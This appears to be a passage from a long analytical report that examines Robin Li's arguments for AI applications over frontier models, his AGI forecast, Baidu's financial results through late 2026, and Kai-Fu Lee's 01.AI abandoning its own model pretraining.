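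Profit growth is also too strict a test of whether AI spending is a bubble. Suppose ten delivery companies all use AI to halve the cost of processing an order, and competition then forces them to pass the savings on to customers. None of them makes more profit than before, but all ten will keep paying for AI because any company that gave it up would lose money. Their spending is therefore sustainable. The more worrying case is a company that buys token allowances for its staff as an experiment, sees no benefit and cancels them. It is impossible to tell these two cases apart from aggregate profits, and Li doesn't distinguish between them in his remarks.

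### Daily active agents

To address the problem of measurement, Li proposed a metric at Create 2026 called "daily active agents", which Baidu (2026) defines as the number of agents actively working and delivering results each day. He modeled it on daily active users, the standard measure of success for mobile apps, and predicted that the number of daily active agents worldwide could eventually pass 10 billion. The research firm IDC has since estimated 28.6 million active agents in 2025 and forecast 79.4 million for 2026, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026).

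Li reasonably objects to counting tokens because they measure cost rather than value. China's daily token use rose more than a thousandfold between early 2024 and March 2026, but an agent can use 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as a simple question needs. Much of the increase could therefore come from tasks that need more tokens rather than from more useful results. A badly designed agent that needs twice as many tokens to do the same job would also raise the total.

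Counting agents has a similar weakness, though. Cheng's examples include a Baidu agent that made the operating system of an automated terminal at Qingdao Port 10.21% more efficient. It would count as one active agent, the same as an agent that designs a poster. A company could also raise its count by dividing one job among ten agents.

Baidu's internal figures illustrate the difference between activity and output. Xinhua reports that over a year, the company's daily active agents rose from 5,000 to 37,000, and the tasks they completed rose from 84,000 a week to more than 1 million. The average rose from about 17 tasks a week per agent to at least 27, an improvement that a count of agents does not show.

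Research and development output per employee rose by 40%, according to Ziniu News' *如何让AI推进智能组织建设？* (2026). The company doesn't explain how it measured this, and the period may differ from that of the task figures. Still, output per person grew far less than the number of tasks, which rose about twelvefold, much as in the GitHub study. He Junjie, who runs Baidu's human resources, said at the same event that the benefits of AI over the past year had mostly stayed at the level of individuals.

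### Baidu's interest in the argument

Li's critics noticed at once that his advice suited Baidu. Confino (2023), in *Building AI models is an ‘enormous waste of social resources’*, pointed out that he gave the Shenzhen speech only a month after Baidu launched Ernie 4.0. In it, Li claimed that software developers were calling Ernie more often than the other 200 or so Chinese models combined. If newcomers had stopped building models, many of their potential customers would have gone to Baidu. Subsidies for companies that adopted existing models would also have helped Baidu.

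In the speech, Li also came closest to explaining how Baidu could consistently keep improving Ernie while telling others not to start their own models. He compared a large model to an operating system and said developers should build many different applications on a small number of existing models. He pointed to the smartphone era, when companies such as Uber built large businesses on other companies' platforms. By this reasoning, a country needs only a few good models and Baidu already had one, though that doesn't show that Baidu's model should be among the few.

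His later advice has also tended to match what Baidu was selling. In July 2024, when Ernie was a closed model, he argued that closed models were more powerful than open ones of the same size and cheaper to run. By late 2025 Baidu had released open-weight models, and he told Campbell that the best model was the one that suited the application, whether open or closed. At an event where Baidu launched several agent products, he proposed counting active agents. In November 2026 he urged companies to reorganize around AI, and Caixin's *百度李彦宏：企业应围绕AI重新设计组织形态* (2026) linked the message to Baidu's effort to win users for its agents.

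None of this makes Li's argument wrong, and not all of Baidu's interests favor it. Baidu's chip and cloud businesses gain from the infrastructure spending that Li worries about. At Baidu World in 2025, Li also promised to keep investing in frontier models and called the speed of technological iteration "the only competitive moat".

The comparison with operating systems has become less convincing since 2023. An application can often switch to another language model with small changes, while moving an app from one phone system to another usually means rewriting much of it. In autumn 2026 Baidu opened a marketplace where customers can compare and buy tokens from many models. Li said that the many new models, which varied widely in price and quality, had made it hard for customers to know which to trust. Baidu tests the models and rates their suppliers. Within about a month the marketplace was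 handling more than 700 billion tokens a day. By making it easier to switch, Baidu is giving developers less reason to settle on a few models, including its own.

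## Robin Li's doubts about AGI itself

Li's argument for applications would stand even if AGI were close, but he has also expressed doubts about AGI. In May 2024 he said it was more than ten years away. In his November 2025 interview with Campbell, he raised a separate doubt, questioning whether one model could ever be better than everyone at everything.

### The forecast at VivaTech

Li made the forecast on May 22, 2024, at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, in a half-hour conversation with Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis. He thought people who said AGI was two or five years away were too optimistic. NBC Bay Area contrasted him with Elon Musk, who expected AGI by 2026, and with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who expected it in the "reasonably close-ish future".

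Li defined AGI as AI that is as smart as a human, or sometimes smarter. He said the most powerful models were far from that and that nobody knew how to get there. This is a good reason to be unsure when AGI will arrive, but not a reason to expect it late. If researchers can't tell what is missing, it could be one idea or a dozen. Kai-Fu Lee's seven-year forecast was at least extrapolated from measured improvement between generations of models.

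Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, sounded more hopeful three weeks later. According to Baidu Tech Salon's *Why Large Models Signal the Dawn of General AI*, he told a Beijing conference that large models show a way to AGI because they apply so widely and combine so many abilities. This doesn't contradict Li's forecast, since AGI could still be far off, but Wang was more confident that large models lead toward it.

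Li did want AGI. He complained to Lévy that AI was improving too slowly, and he thought human-level AI could solve "the population problem". KrASIA's *Baidu CEO Robin Li urges faster AI development at Paris tech event* gives his reasoning. A country's output is its population times each person's productivity. Li put France's population at about 80 million (it is closer to 70 million) and said AGI could give the country the productivity of eight billion people, 100 times as many. He left out the cost of the chips and electricity. He also argued that work on applications would speed up progress in foundation models, as Yicai Global reported, so in 2024 he was putting applications first partly to get better models.

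### Judging the forecast before 2034

Nobody can confirm Li's forecast until after May 22, 2034, but it would be wrong if AGI arrived before then. The two and a half years without AGI so far are only slight evidence for it, because someone who expected AGI in 2030 would have predicted the same. Li correctly rejected forecasts that AGI would arrive within two years, which expired in May 2026. He also rejected five-year forecasts, which run until May 2029 and look much stronger now than they did in 2024.

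In autumn 2026, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of the AI lab DeepMind, both described AGI as still in the future but close. Hassabis expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He uses the term for an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, which is close to what Li meant by AGI in Paris.

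If Legg's estimate is right and his definition matches Li's, Li's forecast has at most a 35% chance of coming true. It also requires that AGI not arrive between January 2028 and May 2034. If AGI had a 5% chance of arriving in each of those years, given that it had not arrived already, the forecast would have about a 25% chance overall (0.35 × 0.95^6.4). With a 15% chance each year, that falls to about 12%.

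Legg's number is one person's judgment, and he and Hassabis both have ties to a company that sells AI. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, AI experts too cautious, and superforecasters and the public more cautious still. His scores cover short-term predictions of measures such as revenue and test results, so they are only a rough guide to forecasts of AGI.

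AI models have changed a great deal since Li called them far from human intelligence. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which its model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, the decades-old question of whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras explained in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

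Li defined AGI as AI that is as smart as a human, but he didn't specify which human or which tasks he had in mind, so people could still disagree in 2034 about whether he was right. AI is already better than almost everyone at solving hard mathematical problems, but the evidence is more mixed on whether it can learn any job that a person could. Wang Xingxing, who founded the robot maker Unitree, said in November 2026 that getting robots' models to handle unfamiliar situations was still a major bottleneck, though he expected a breakthrough soon, according to Yicai Global.

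Li seems to have become less sure about the distant future. In Paris he had called progress too slow, but when Campbell asked him how AI would change society in ten years, he said the technology was moving too fast for him to imagine it. He added that a year earlier he couldn't have imagined how powerful AI would become. He didn't withdraw his forecast that AGI won't arrive within ten years, but he has little basis for it if he can't imagine how AI will change society in that time.

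### The "Manhattan Project" and the single model

Campbell also asked about American policymakers who want a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, a reference to the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Li agreed that mainstream opinion in the United States saw AI this way, with the state investing hugely in "so-called AGI" to get ahead of China and everyone else. He said China cared more about applications because its many factories need to make things cheaply and efficiently.

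Some Americans do think like this. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. But private companies pay for most American AI development, and later in the same interview Li said that Baidu probably could not match the investment of Google and OpenAI. He also overstates how much Chinese companies agree, since DeepSeek's founder had said in 2023 that his company was going to build AGI.

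Li then said he wasn't convinced there could be an AGI in the sense of one model that suits every purpose and is "better than anyone at every aspect". When Campbell asked whether he was putting AGI aside, Li replied, "I don't think about AGI a lot." He added that he didn't think anyone should try to build a super-smart AI that could be everything for everyone.

Across several answers, Li argues that solving a problem takes knowledge of it as well as intelligence, and that much of this knowledge belongs to the people who work in a particular factory or business. A developer can't train one model to suit all of these workplaces, so it has to choose which skills to improve. Other developers will choose differently, so no model will lead at everything. He concludes that a company should train its model for the applications it cares about, as Baidu says it does with Ernie.

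Li said that neither OpenAI nor Google could build a model that was better than anyone at everything. "Anyone" could mean other models or humans, and Li was answering a question about how Ernie could stand out from its competitors. He may well be right that no model will beat every other model on every task. But a model could come second to some specialized model in every field and still be better than every human in all of them, which would make it AGI by almost any definition.

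AGI, as usually defined, also doesn't have to be the best at anything. In Paris in 2024, Li himself defined it only as AI that is as smart as a human. By late 2025 he was rejecting a far more demanding idea, so his doubts are no reason to think that AGI by his 2024 definition is impossible.

Li didn't invent the demanding definition of AGI, though. *Two Loops* requires AGI to outperform the smartest people at every task. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Li's disagreement with these forecasters is substantive, but "virtually all" allows exceptions that "every" doesn't.

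### The Einstein example

Li told Campbell that applications matter because even someone as smart as Einstein would struggle to solve a problem without knowing it existed. He thought this gave China an advantage. It has many uses for AI that can't be found elsewhere, he said, and he hoped to solve those problems before Americans realized they were there.

Suppose a textile factory loses 3% of its output every August because one warehouse gets damp, and only the night foreman has noticed. Li is right that a brilliant model in a distant data center can't fix this without information from the factory. But a specialized model trained on data from a thousand other textile factories would need that information too.

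A company can supply that information without training a new model. It can include documents with the question, or give the model tools to search production records and read sensors. With the humidity readings and the monthly losses, a capable general model might find the problem before anyone mentioned it. Baidu's general model, Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, accepts up to a million tokens at once, according to Xinhua, which is enough for several long books.

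At Baidu World in November 2026, Li advised companies to record what experienced employees know, which amounts to much the same thing. Baidu says it has recorded more than 20,000 such skills. If agents can take local knowledge from a shared store, the model behind them doesn't have to contain it. But the foreman still has to tell someone about the damp, and Li's point is strongest for knowledge that nobody has recorded.

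Einstein is also an awkward example, because part of his achievement was noticing problems. He worked toward general relativity after seeing that Newton's theory of gravity didn't fit his own special relativity. Hassabis has proposed a test along these lines, training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The mathematical proofs of 2026 were easier in one respect, because mathematicians had already posed the questions. They provide strong evidence that AI can solve known problems but little evidence about whether it can find new ones.

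### Specialized models at Baidu

Baidu's own experience is some evidence against specialized models. When Ernie was new, many Baidu engineers wanted to train models for their own parts of the business, so they fine-tuned open models. Li said at Baidu World that these models looked good at first but were out of date after the next upgrade of the base model. Baidu then barred its business units from training models and left the work to a dedicated department, according to the Economic Observer's *李彦宏对话杨元庆* (2026).

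These cases show that a specialized model can lose its lead as soon as someone releases a better general model. A company that wants to keep the lead has to pay for the specialized training repeatedly. But the specialized models here were fairly light adaptations of other developers' models, so they don't prove that a general model will always overtake a specialized one. Baichuan-M4, which had much more work behind it, beat strong general models on medical questions in mid-2026.

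Specialized models have a more secure advantage in cost and speed. For a hypothetical search engine that answers 500 million queries a day, replacing a large general model that costs 0.01 yuan per query with a small search model that costs 0.001 yuan would save 4.5 million yuan a day, or about 1.6 billion yuan a year. The small model may be worth using even if its answers are slightly worse, and users may prefer it if it replies in half the time. Baidu also released a model of this kind at Baidu World, built to give search users fast answers.

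This reason for specialized models would still hold if AGI arrived, so Li could be wrong about what one model can do and still be right to train models for particular uses. Developers might even use the best general model to make the small, cheap ones by training them on its answers, a technique called distillation.

### Li's statements later in 2026

Coverage of Li's main speeches in May and November 2026 does not report him giving a new date for AGI or retracting the old one. He talked about agents and how companies should reorganize. At Baidu World, he said competition in AI was moving from model strength to whether an organization can use the model, according to Red Star Capital Bureau's *百度李彦宏最新判断* (2026). At the APEC summit a few days later, Wang Xingxing called the moment in AI the "most exciting", while Li called it the "most urgent" because companies needed to start earning money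 from AI.

Self-evolution, one of Li's newer themes, is closer to the reasons others expect AGI soon. In May he called it a defining theme of the AI era, TechNode reported, and Baidu has used AI to speed up Ernie. Its engineers set a target for the speed of Ernie 5.5 Flash, marked which code an automated research system could change, and kept their existing tests. The system then proposed changes, wrote the code and ran the experiments. In tests on one of Baidu's own chips, the system's best version generated text about 6.2 times as fast as the original, according to a promotional article on Caixin's website (2026).

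The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts mainly because it estimates that AI is already speeding up research at one leading lab. Baidu's example is much narrower, since an existing model became faster but not more intelligent. People also chose the problem, so the example does not count against Li's point about Einstein.

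## How Baidu fared after 2025

Li has run both Baidu's models and its applications since before the boom, so the company's results are the most direct test of his advice. By late 2026, revenue from its AI applications had barely grown in two years, advertising was shrinking, and nearly all of the company's growth came from renting out computing power. These results could mean that his advice was wrong or just that Baidu followed it poorly.

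### From closed models to open weights

In 2024 Li argued for keeping Ernie closed. At Baidu's Create conference that April, he predicted that open models would fall further behind. He said Baidu could get strong small models by shrinking its largest one. He also thought closed models could make money, which would pay for chips and researchers. Baidu was also charging consumers 59.9 yuan a month for the best version of Ernie Bot.

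Baidu abandoned this policy within a month of DeepSeek's release of R1. In February 2025 it announced that the chatbot would become free on April 1, citing falling costs, and that it would release the Ernie 4.5 models with open weights on June 30. Li told investors that month that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much open models help adoption, because people try them out of curiosity. Baidu made the chatbot free early, on March 16, the day it launched Ernie 4.5. It published ten open models on June 30, the largest with 424 billion parameters.

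Baidu cut its model prices in April 2025. Ernie 4.5 Turbo cost 80% less than Ernie 4.5, which the company had released less than six weeks earlier. Li said lower costs would free developers to build applications.

The new policy fits Li's views on applications better than the old one. Someone who thinks the value lies in applications should want models to be cheap and easy to get, but when Li argued for closed models in 2024, he assumed that a model could earn good money by itself. The change also left Baidu with less to charge for, so its applications had to earn more.

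In November 2025, Baidu unveiled Ernie 5.0, a single model that handles text, images, audio and video. It updated the model in January 2026. Li thinks no developer can lead at everything, so Baidu tuned Ernie for applications such as search and digital humans, the lifelike video presenters that merchants use to sell goods.

### How Baidu counts AI revenue

Baidu reports its AI revenue as a share of Baidu General Business, its name for everything except the video-streaming company iQIYI. Baidu's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) divides the AI revenue into three lines. "AI Cloud Infra" is computing power and model services for companies. "AI Applications" includes the coding product Miaoda and two products older than the current AI boom, the document library Wenku and the storage service Baidu Drive. "AI-native marketing" covers the agents and digital humans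 that advertisers pay for. The figures come from unaudited internal accounts.

The table gives revenue in billions of yuan.

| Quarter | Total | Advertising | AI cloud | AI applications | AI-native marketing | AI share of general business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 31.2 | 15.3 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 39% |
| Q4 2025 | 32.7 | about 15 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 43% |
| Q1 2026 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 52% |
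| Q2 2026 | 31.3 | 13.1 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Q3 2026 | 30.8 | 11.9 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 53% |

When the AI share first passed half in early 2026, Li called it "a clear signal that AI has become the core driver of Baidu" (Baidu, 2026). The share is less impressive than it sounds for three reasons.

Leaving out iQIYI raises it. Of Baidu's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026, AI made up about 43%.

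The AI share also rises when the rest of the business shrinks. Baidu's "legacy" revenue, mostly traditional advertising, fell from 12.5 billion yuan to 9.4 billion over the year to that quarter. If it had held steady, the AI share would have reached about 47% instead of 53%.

AI-native marketing is also advertising. In each quarter for which Baidu gives all the figures, legacy revenue and AI-native marketing add up almost exactly to the advertising total. If a clinic stops paying 1 million yuan a year for search links and pays the same amount for an AI agent that answers patients' questions, Baidu's AI revenue rises by 1 million yuan a year but its total revenue stays the same.

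In 2025, Baidu's total revenue fell 3% to 129.1 billion yuan, while its AI revenue rose 48% to 40.0 billion. More than half of the 13 billion yuan increase in AI revenue came from AI-native marketing, which quadrupled to 9.8 billion. Cloud revenue grew by 5 billion, and application revenue grew by only 0.4 billion, from 9.8 billion.

### Search and advertising

Search is Baidu's most important application, and the company has rebuilt it so that an AI-written answer appears above the links. Baidu told investors in August 2025 that the change would improve the experience for users, but that advertising would come under pressure in the near term (Baidu, 2025). That pressure has lasted, with advertising revenue falling 22% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

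快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026) explains that advertisers pay Baidu when someone clicks on a sponsored link, and people who have already read a good answer click less. Baidu itself attributes the recent fall in AI-native marketing to a weak economy, changing competition and its decision to put users' experience ahead of short-term income.

The last of these reasons is less convincing because Baidu lost users. Its main app had 708 million monthly users in September 2025 and 604 million a year later, a drop of 15%, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). Dividing each quarter's advertising revenue by these figures gives 21.6 yuan per user in 2025 and 19.7 yuan in 2026, a drop of 9%. The estimate is crude, since Baidu also sells advertising outside the app, but it suggests that losing users reduced advertising revenue more than showing fewer ads to each remaining user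 did. Even more people might have left if Baidu had kept the old search page, as chatbots such as ByteDance's Doubao were growing quickly.

### Digital humans and office tools

Digital humans looked like a success until recently. In the third quarter of 2025, Baidu's AI-native marketing grew 262%, and the company called it a second source of growth. A year later it was down 15%. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that the cost of making one of Baidu's most realistic digital humans has fallen by about 80% since late 2025. If Baidu passes such savings on to merchants, they gain but its revenue falls, so an application can become more useful while earning its developer less.

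People use the AI features in Baidu's Wenku and Drive more, but they don't pay Baidu more. The share of daily users who try those features was 60.7% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, and Kuku, a joint product of the two services, has 50 million monthly users. Yet revenue from AI applications as a whole was flat.

Baidu has also built agents for work. Miaoda turns a description in ordinary language into a working app, and Baidu says the research firm IDC rated its performance among the best in China. Famou, which looks for better ways to run factories and other operations, has customers in 25 of China's 41 industrial categories, though a single customer is enough for a category to count.

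Baidu released an enterprise edition of DuMate, its general office agent, in June 2026. 杨 reports that DuMate came first on DeepResearch Bench II, a test of in-depth research, but it came tenth in QuestMobile's September ranking of Chinese AI apps by monthly users. Baidu doesn't report revenue for DuMate or Miaoda separately in its results releases, but its whole applications line brings in about 2.6 billion yuan a quarter, so neither can yet be a large business.

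### Robotaxis

Of Baidu's applications, the robotaxi service Apollo Go has grown most clearly. It gave 3.1 million rides in the third quarter of 2025, more than three times as many as a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Baidu Q3 adjusted net profit declines while AI revenue grows over 50%* (2025). It gave 3.4 million in the fourth quarter, all without a driver. RTTNews' *Baidu Q1 profit drops AI revenues rise sees AI growth ahead* reported 3.2 million rides in the first quarter of 2026, with a peak of more than 350,000 in one week in March.

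Baidu then stopped highlighting rides. In its second-quarter release, it instead reported more than 350 million autonomous kilometers driven since the service began (Baidu, 2026). The total was above 390 million by the end of October, including 34 million in the third quarter. The fleet drove about 11 million kilometers a month that quarter, compared with roughly 9 million a month between February and August. These distances include testing, so they are a poor substitute for passenger counts. Apollo Go now operates or tests in 30 cities, and it doubled its Dubai fleet in the third quarter.

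Apollo Go is still a small business. At a hypothetical fare of 20 yuan, 3.4 million rides would bring in 68 million yuan, or about 0.3% of Baidu's general business revenue that quarter. Apollo Go is also weak evidence on whether companies should put language-model applications first. Baidu started it years before ChatGPT, and its growth depends far more on vehicle costs, safety and permits than on Ernie.

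### Cloud and Kunlun chips

In the third quarter of 2026, Baidu's AI revenue was 3.6 billion yuan higher than a year earlier. Cloud revenue grew by 4 billion, so the rest of its AI revenue shrank. Revenue from GPU cloud, in which customers rent AI chips by subscription, rose 191%. Sales of tokens to outside customers rose 1,159%, according to 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026), though that percentage means little without the starting figure. Growth has also been uneven, with cloud revenue lower in the third quarter than in the first.

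Cloud services are less profitable than search advertising because every extra customer for computing power needs chips, buildings and electricity, while an extra ad costs Baidu almost nothing to show. According to calculations in 凤凰网财经's *百度三季度收入持平利润大降* (2026), Baidu kept 39.4% of its general business revenue after direct costs, down from 47.3% a year earlier. Operating profit from that business, excluding stock awards and similar items, was 1.69 billion yuan, less than half the previous quarter's. The fall was partly due to an increase in customer bills that Baidu may never collect.

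The business also consumes cash. Excluding iQIYI, Baidu's capital expenditure was 18.7 billion yuan in the second and third quarters of 2026, compared with 12.0 billion in all of 2025. Its bank loans roughly doubled in nine months to 51 billion yuan. Baidu holds 276.6 billion yuan in cash and investments, so it can afford this for some time. Li told investors that new cloud infrastructure was paying for itself faster than before, and Baidu's three largest GPU cloud customers all renewed for several years, according to a promotional article on Caixin's website. Baidu doesn't disclose the cloud unit's profit, so outsiders can't check how quickly it is recovering its investment.

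Kunlunxin, the chip unit, is an even stranger success for a man who wants the industry's value to move into applications. It began as a Baidu department in 2012 and later became a separate company under Baidu's control. On January 1, 2026, it applied confidentially for a listing in Hong Kong. In June it was seeking a valuation of $50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), whose headline gives the figure in Singapore dollars. Tencent was already a customer, according to 杨's *消息称百度旗下昆仑芯瞄准 500 亿美元估值，计划赴港 IPO* (2026). Baidu expects its next chip, the M100, to be ready for mass production by the end of the year (东方财富网, 2026).

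On November 17, the day after the third-quarter results, Baidu's shares closed in Hong Kong at their lowest price in five years, valuing the company at HK$193.8 billion, or about $25 billion. At the $50 billion valuation targeted five months earlier, half of Kunlunxin would be worth as much as all of Baidu, including its search engine, cloud, robotaxis and cash. Investors clearly did not accept both valuations. The $50 billion may have reflected more than what buyers thought of the shares, because some had been asked to order chips worth three to seven times their planned investment.

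These results fit the pyramid Li described in 2025, with most of the value in chips, better than they fit his advice. Baidu's own accounts have moved toward that pyramid. Its AI cloud earned 1.5 times as much as its AI applications in 2024 and more than three times as much by the third quarter of 2026. Adding AI-native marketing to the applications lowers the later ratio to about 1.6, which is still far from the inverted pyramid he wants.

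Some of the cloud revenue may come from other companies' useful applications, which would support Li's view of the wider industry. He said at Baidu World that demand for computing used to come mainly from training and now comes from both training and inference. The inference probably serves applications of some kind. But Baidu still profits from companies that train models, perhaps including some that Li thinks should not be building them.

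### Two paths at Baidu World 2026

On November 12, four days before the results, Li opened the Baidu World conference in Beijing by describing two paths for large models, one that raises the upper limit of intelligence and one that produces practical value in industry. He said Baidu would follow both, continuing to invest in more advanced foundation models while optimizing models for applications, according to 每日经济新闻's *百度发布两款文心应用模型* (2026).

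Baidu released two models for the second path that day. One was the fast search model, which also has to understand complicated questions and use tools, and the other generates detailed facial expressions and movements for video. For the first path, Baidu already had Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, a general model with 280 billion parameters that it introduced earlier that month. Baidu says this model ranked second among the world's open models on a test of web development.

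Li spoke mainly about reorganizing companies around AI, rather than about either path. He predicted that jobs would increasingly fall into two groups: "builders", who create products, and "sellers", whose work depends on communication and trust (TechNode, 2026).

The promise to pursue both paths is softer than Li's rhetoric in 2023, although Baidu had never stopped building foundation models. Pursuing both is also expensive, yet Baidu's research and development spending fell 8% in 2025 to 20.4 billion yuan, mainly because of lower staff costs, and was down another 7% in the third quarter of 2026. The decline doesn't prove that Baidu is spending less on Ernie, since the total also covers self-driving and other projects, and some of the new chips may go to training. But a company trying to catch up at the frontier would usually increase its research spending.

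### Poor execution or weak models?

Li's defenders can argue that he was right about applications but that Baidu built the wrong ones or sold them badly. Few companies have had a better starting position than Baidu, which had an early chatbot, a search engine that most of China knew and an app with more than 700 million users. DuMate ranked first in a research test but tenth in users, which looks like a failure to win customers with a capable product. So does the fact that AI use in Wenku and Drive grew while revenue did not.

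The other reading is that Baidu's products suffered because its models fell behind. 凤凰网财经 cites a Reuters report that some investors think Baidu trails Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, partly because Ernie has lacked a major upgrade, and that Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview got a much cooler reception than earlier versions. This reading would be worse for Li's argument, because it suggests that a company that puts applications ahead of the model race may end up with a model too weak for those applications.

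Baidu's search business gives some evidence that access to a strong model was not enough to stop its decline. In February 2025 Baidu added DeepSeek's R1, one of the best models then available, to its search engine. Its advertising revenue kept falling, and its app later lost about 100 million users. A better model might even have reduced clicks on ads, because people who get a complete answer have less reason to look further. However, people could also use R1 in DeepSeek's own app, so adding it gave them no special reason to stay with Baidu.

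The office tools are better evidence of poor execution. People pay for Drive mostly to store files, and a somewhat weaker model shouldn't prevent Baidu from charging for useful extra features. Another possible explanation is that customers aren't yet willing to pay much for AI applications from any company. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, cited in the promotional article, 80% said AI made individuals more efficient, but only 37% said it had raised their company's operating profit. Businesses that haven't seen AI raise their profits have little reason to buy more software.

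Weak models probably explain part of Baidu's loss of users to chatbots, and poor execution explains more of the flat sales in its office products. The fall in advertising would have been hard to avoid with any model. These results count against the simple idea that a company with decent models and a huge audience will prosper by putting applications first. They don't refute Li's claim about where value will arise in the long run, because other companies may succeed where Baidu has not. Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview came out after the third quarter ended, so sales in 2027 should show more clearly how much a stronger model helps.

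## Kai-Fu Lee's argument from cost and the change of course at 01.AI

Baidu can pay for its Ernie models with advertising revenue, but Kai-Fu Lee's startup 01.AI had no older business to fund its models. In 2024 Lee decided that the company couldn't afford to keep training larger models, and by March 2025 it was building its products on DeepSeek's models instead. His worry about cost was reasonable given 01.AI's revenue, but he underestimated how much investors would give to other startups. Several of those startups kept training and are now among China's leading model developers.

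### From Yi-34B to Yi-Lightning

Lee founded 01.AI in May 2023, according to *Make AI Work*, the company's own account. That November it released Yi-34B, and a funding round valued the company at more than $1 billion.

In March 2024, Lee warned that a reckoning with investors was coming for unprofitable AI companies, according to Hetzner (2024) in *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming*. Two months later, Fortune reported that 01.AI was about to close the second part of a $250 million funding round and planned to start looking for more investors by the end of the year. Lee conceded that 01.AI would be "steps behind" when OpenAI released GPT-5.

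In the same month, 01.AI introduced Yi-Large and said a trillion-parameter successor was already in training. Lee later told the Chinese publication LatePost that Yi-Large had turned out to be neither fast nor cheap, so between May and June 2024 he dropped the plan for a bigger version, Yi-X-Large, presumably the successor 01.AI had just announced. The interview appears in English as Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025).

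01.AI put its effort into Yi-Lightning, which it released in October 2024. Like DeepSeek-V3, it is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many smaller blocks called experts and a router. For each token, the router scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their results. The router and the experts learn together during pretraining, so developers don't assign subjects to the experts.

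If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks four for a token, the model uses only a sixteenth of the layer's expert parameters to process that token. This saves computation but not memory, since the next token may need different experts and the chips have to hold all of them. The design therefore suits a seller with enough customers to keep many chips busy.

Lee said that Yi-Lightning was several times faster than Yi-Large and that 01.AI charged a thirtieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4o. He thought speed would matter more as models began to reason in many steps. If one model takes one second per step and another takes five, a user may hardly notice the difference on a simple question, but a task with twenty steps takes 20 seconds on the first model and 100 seconds on the second.

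### The laboratory with Alibaba Cloud

On January 2, 2025, 01.AI and Alibaba's cloud unit announced a joint laboratory for industrial foundation models. Alibaba was a major investor in 01.AI and developed its own Qwen models. 01.AI had told its pretraining and infrastructure teams in mid-December that they would be reassigned, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, a translated interview with the news outlet 36Kr. By the end of December, members of the pretraining team had job offers from Alibaba. Lee said the laboratory was a natural home for people who still wanted to train very large models.

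Under the agreement, Alibaba would train the very large models and 01.AI would make smaller ones for customers. Lee expected the large models to be most useful as "teachers", which can label examples for a smaller model to learn from or write new training text when good data runs short. He compared 01.AI to a mobile app developer, who doesn't need to rebuild Android first. Robin Li had used much the same comparison in 2023 to argue that China needed only a few foundation models.

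Within days, sources said that Alibaba Cloud and 01.AI had agreed on a price for 01.AI's pretraining team of about 60 people, according to Wu and Lu (2025), in *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team*. Lee denied on WeChat that 01.AI was selling the team, its infrastructure or its computing resources. He told 36Kr that the company trained its models on rented cloud services and had no GPUs to sell. When LatePost asked whether Alibaba had paid anything, Lee wouldn't go into details but said it was not an acquisition of the company's assets.

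Both accounts could be largely true, since Alibaba could have hired the staff and compensated 01.AI without buying any part of the company. Neither side has published the terms, so it is unclear whether Alibaba paid 01.AI. Lee confirmed that most of the people who trained 01.AI's models and ran the systems behind them would become Alibaba employees.

### When 01.AI stopped pretraining

In January 2025, 01.AI stopped working on models larger than Yi-Lightning. The end of its pretraining is often dated to that month, but Lee said at the time, "We will still do pre-training." The company kept a small training team, which was working on a second version of Yi-Lightning.

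Lee told LatePost that no company should insist on pretraining once its results were no better than those of open models. He believed that Yi-Lightning still offered a combination of cost and performance that no open model could replace, and he promised to be pragmatic if that changed.

01.AI's strategy changed almost immediately. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and by the end of the month Chinese chief executives were asking 01.AI for DeepSeek's models. In March, Lee said that 01.AI had made DeepSeek its "primary bet". The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"* reported that the company had stopped training its own language models and now relied entirely on DeepSeek's. So 01.AI gave up pretraining even small general models between late January and March.

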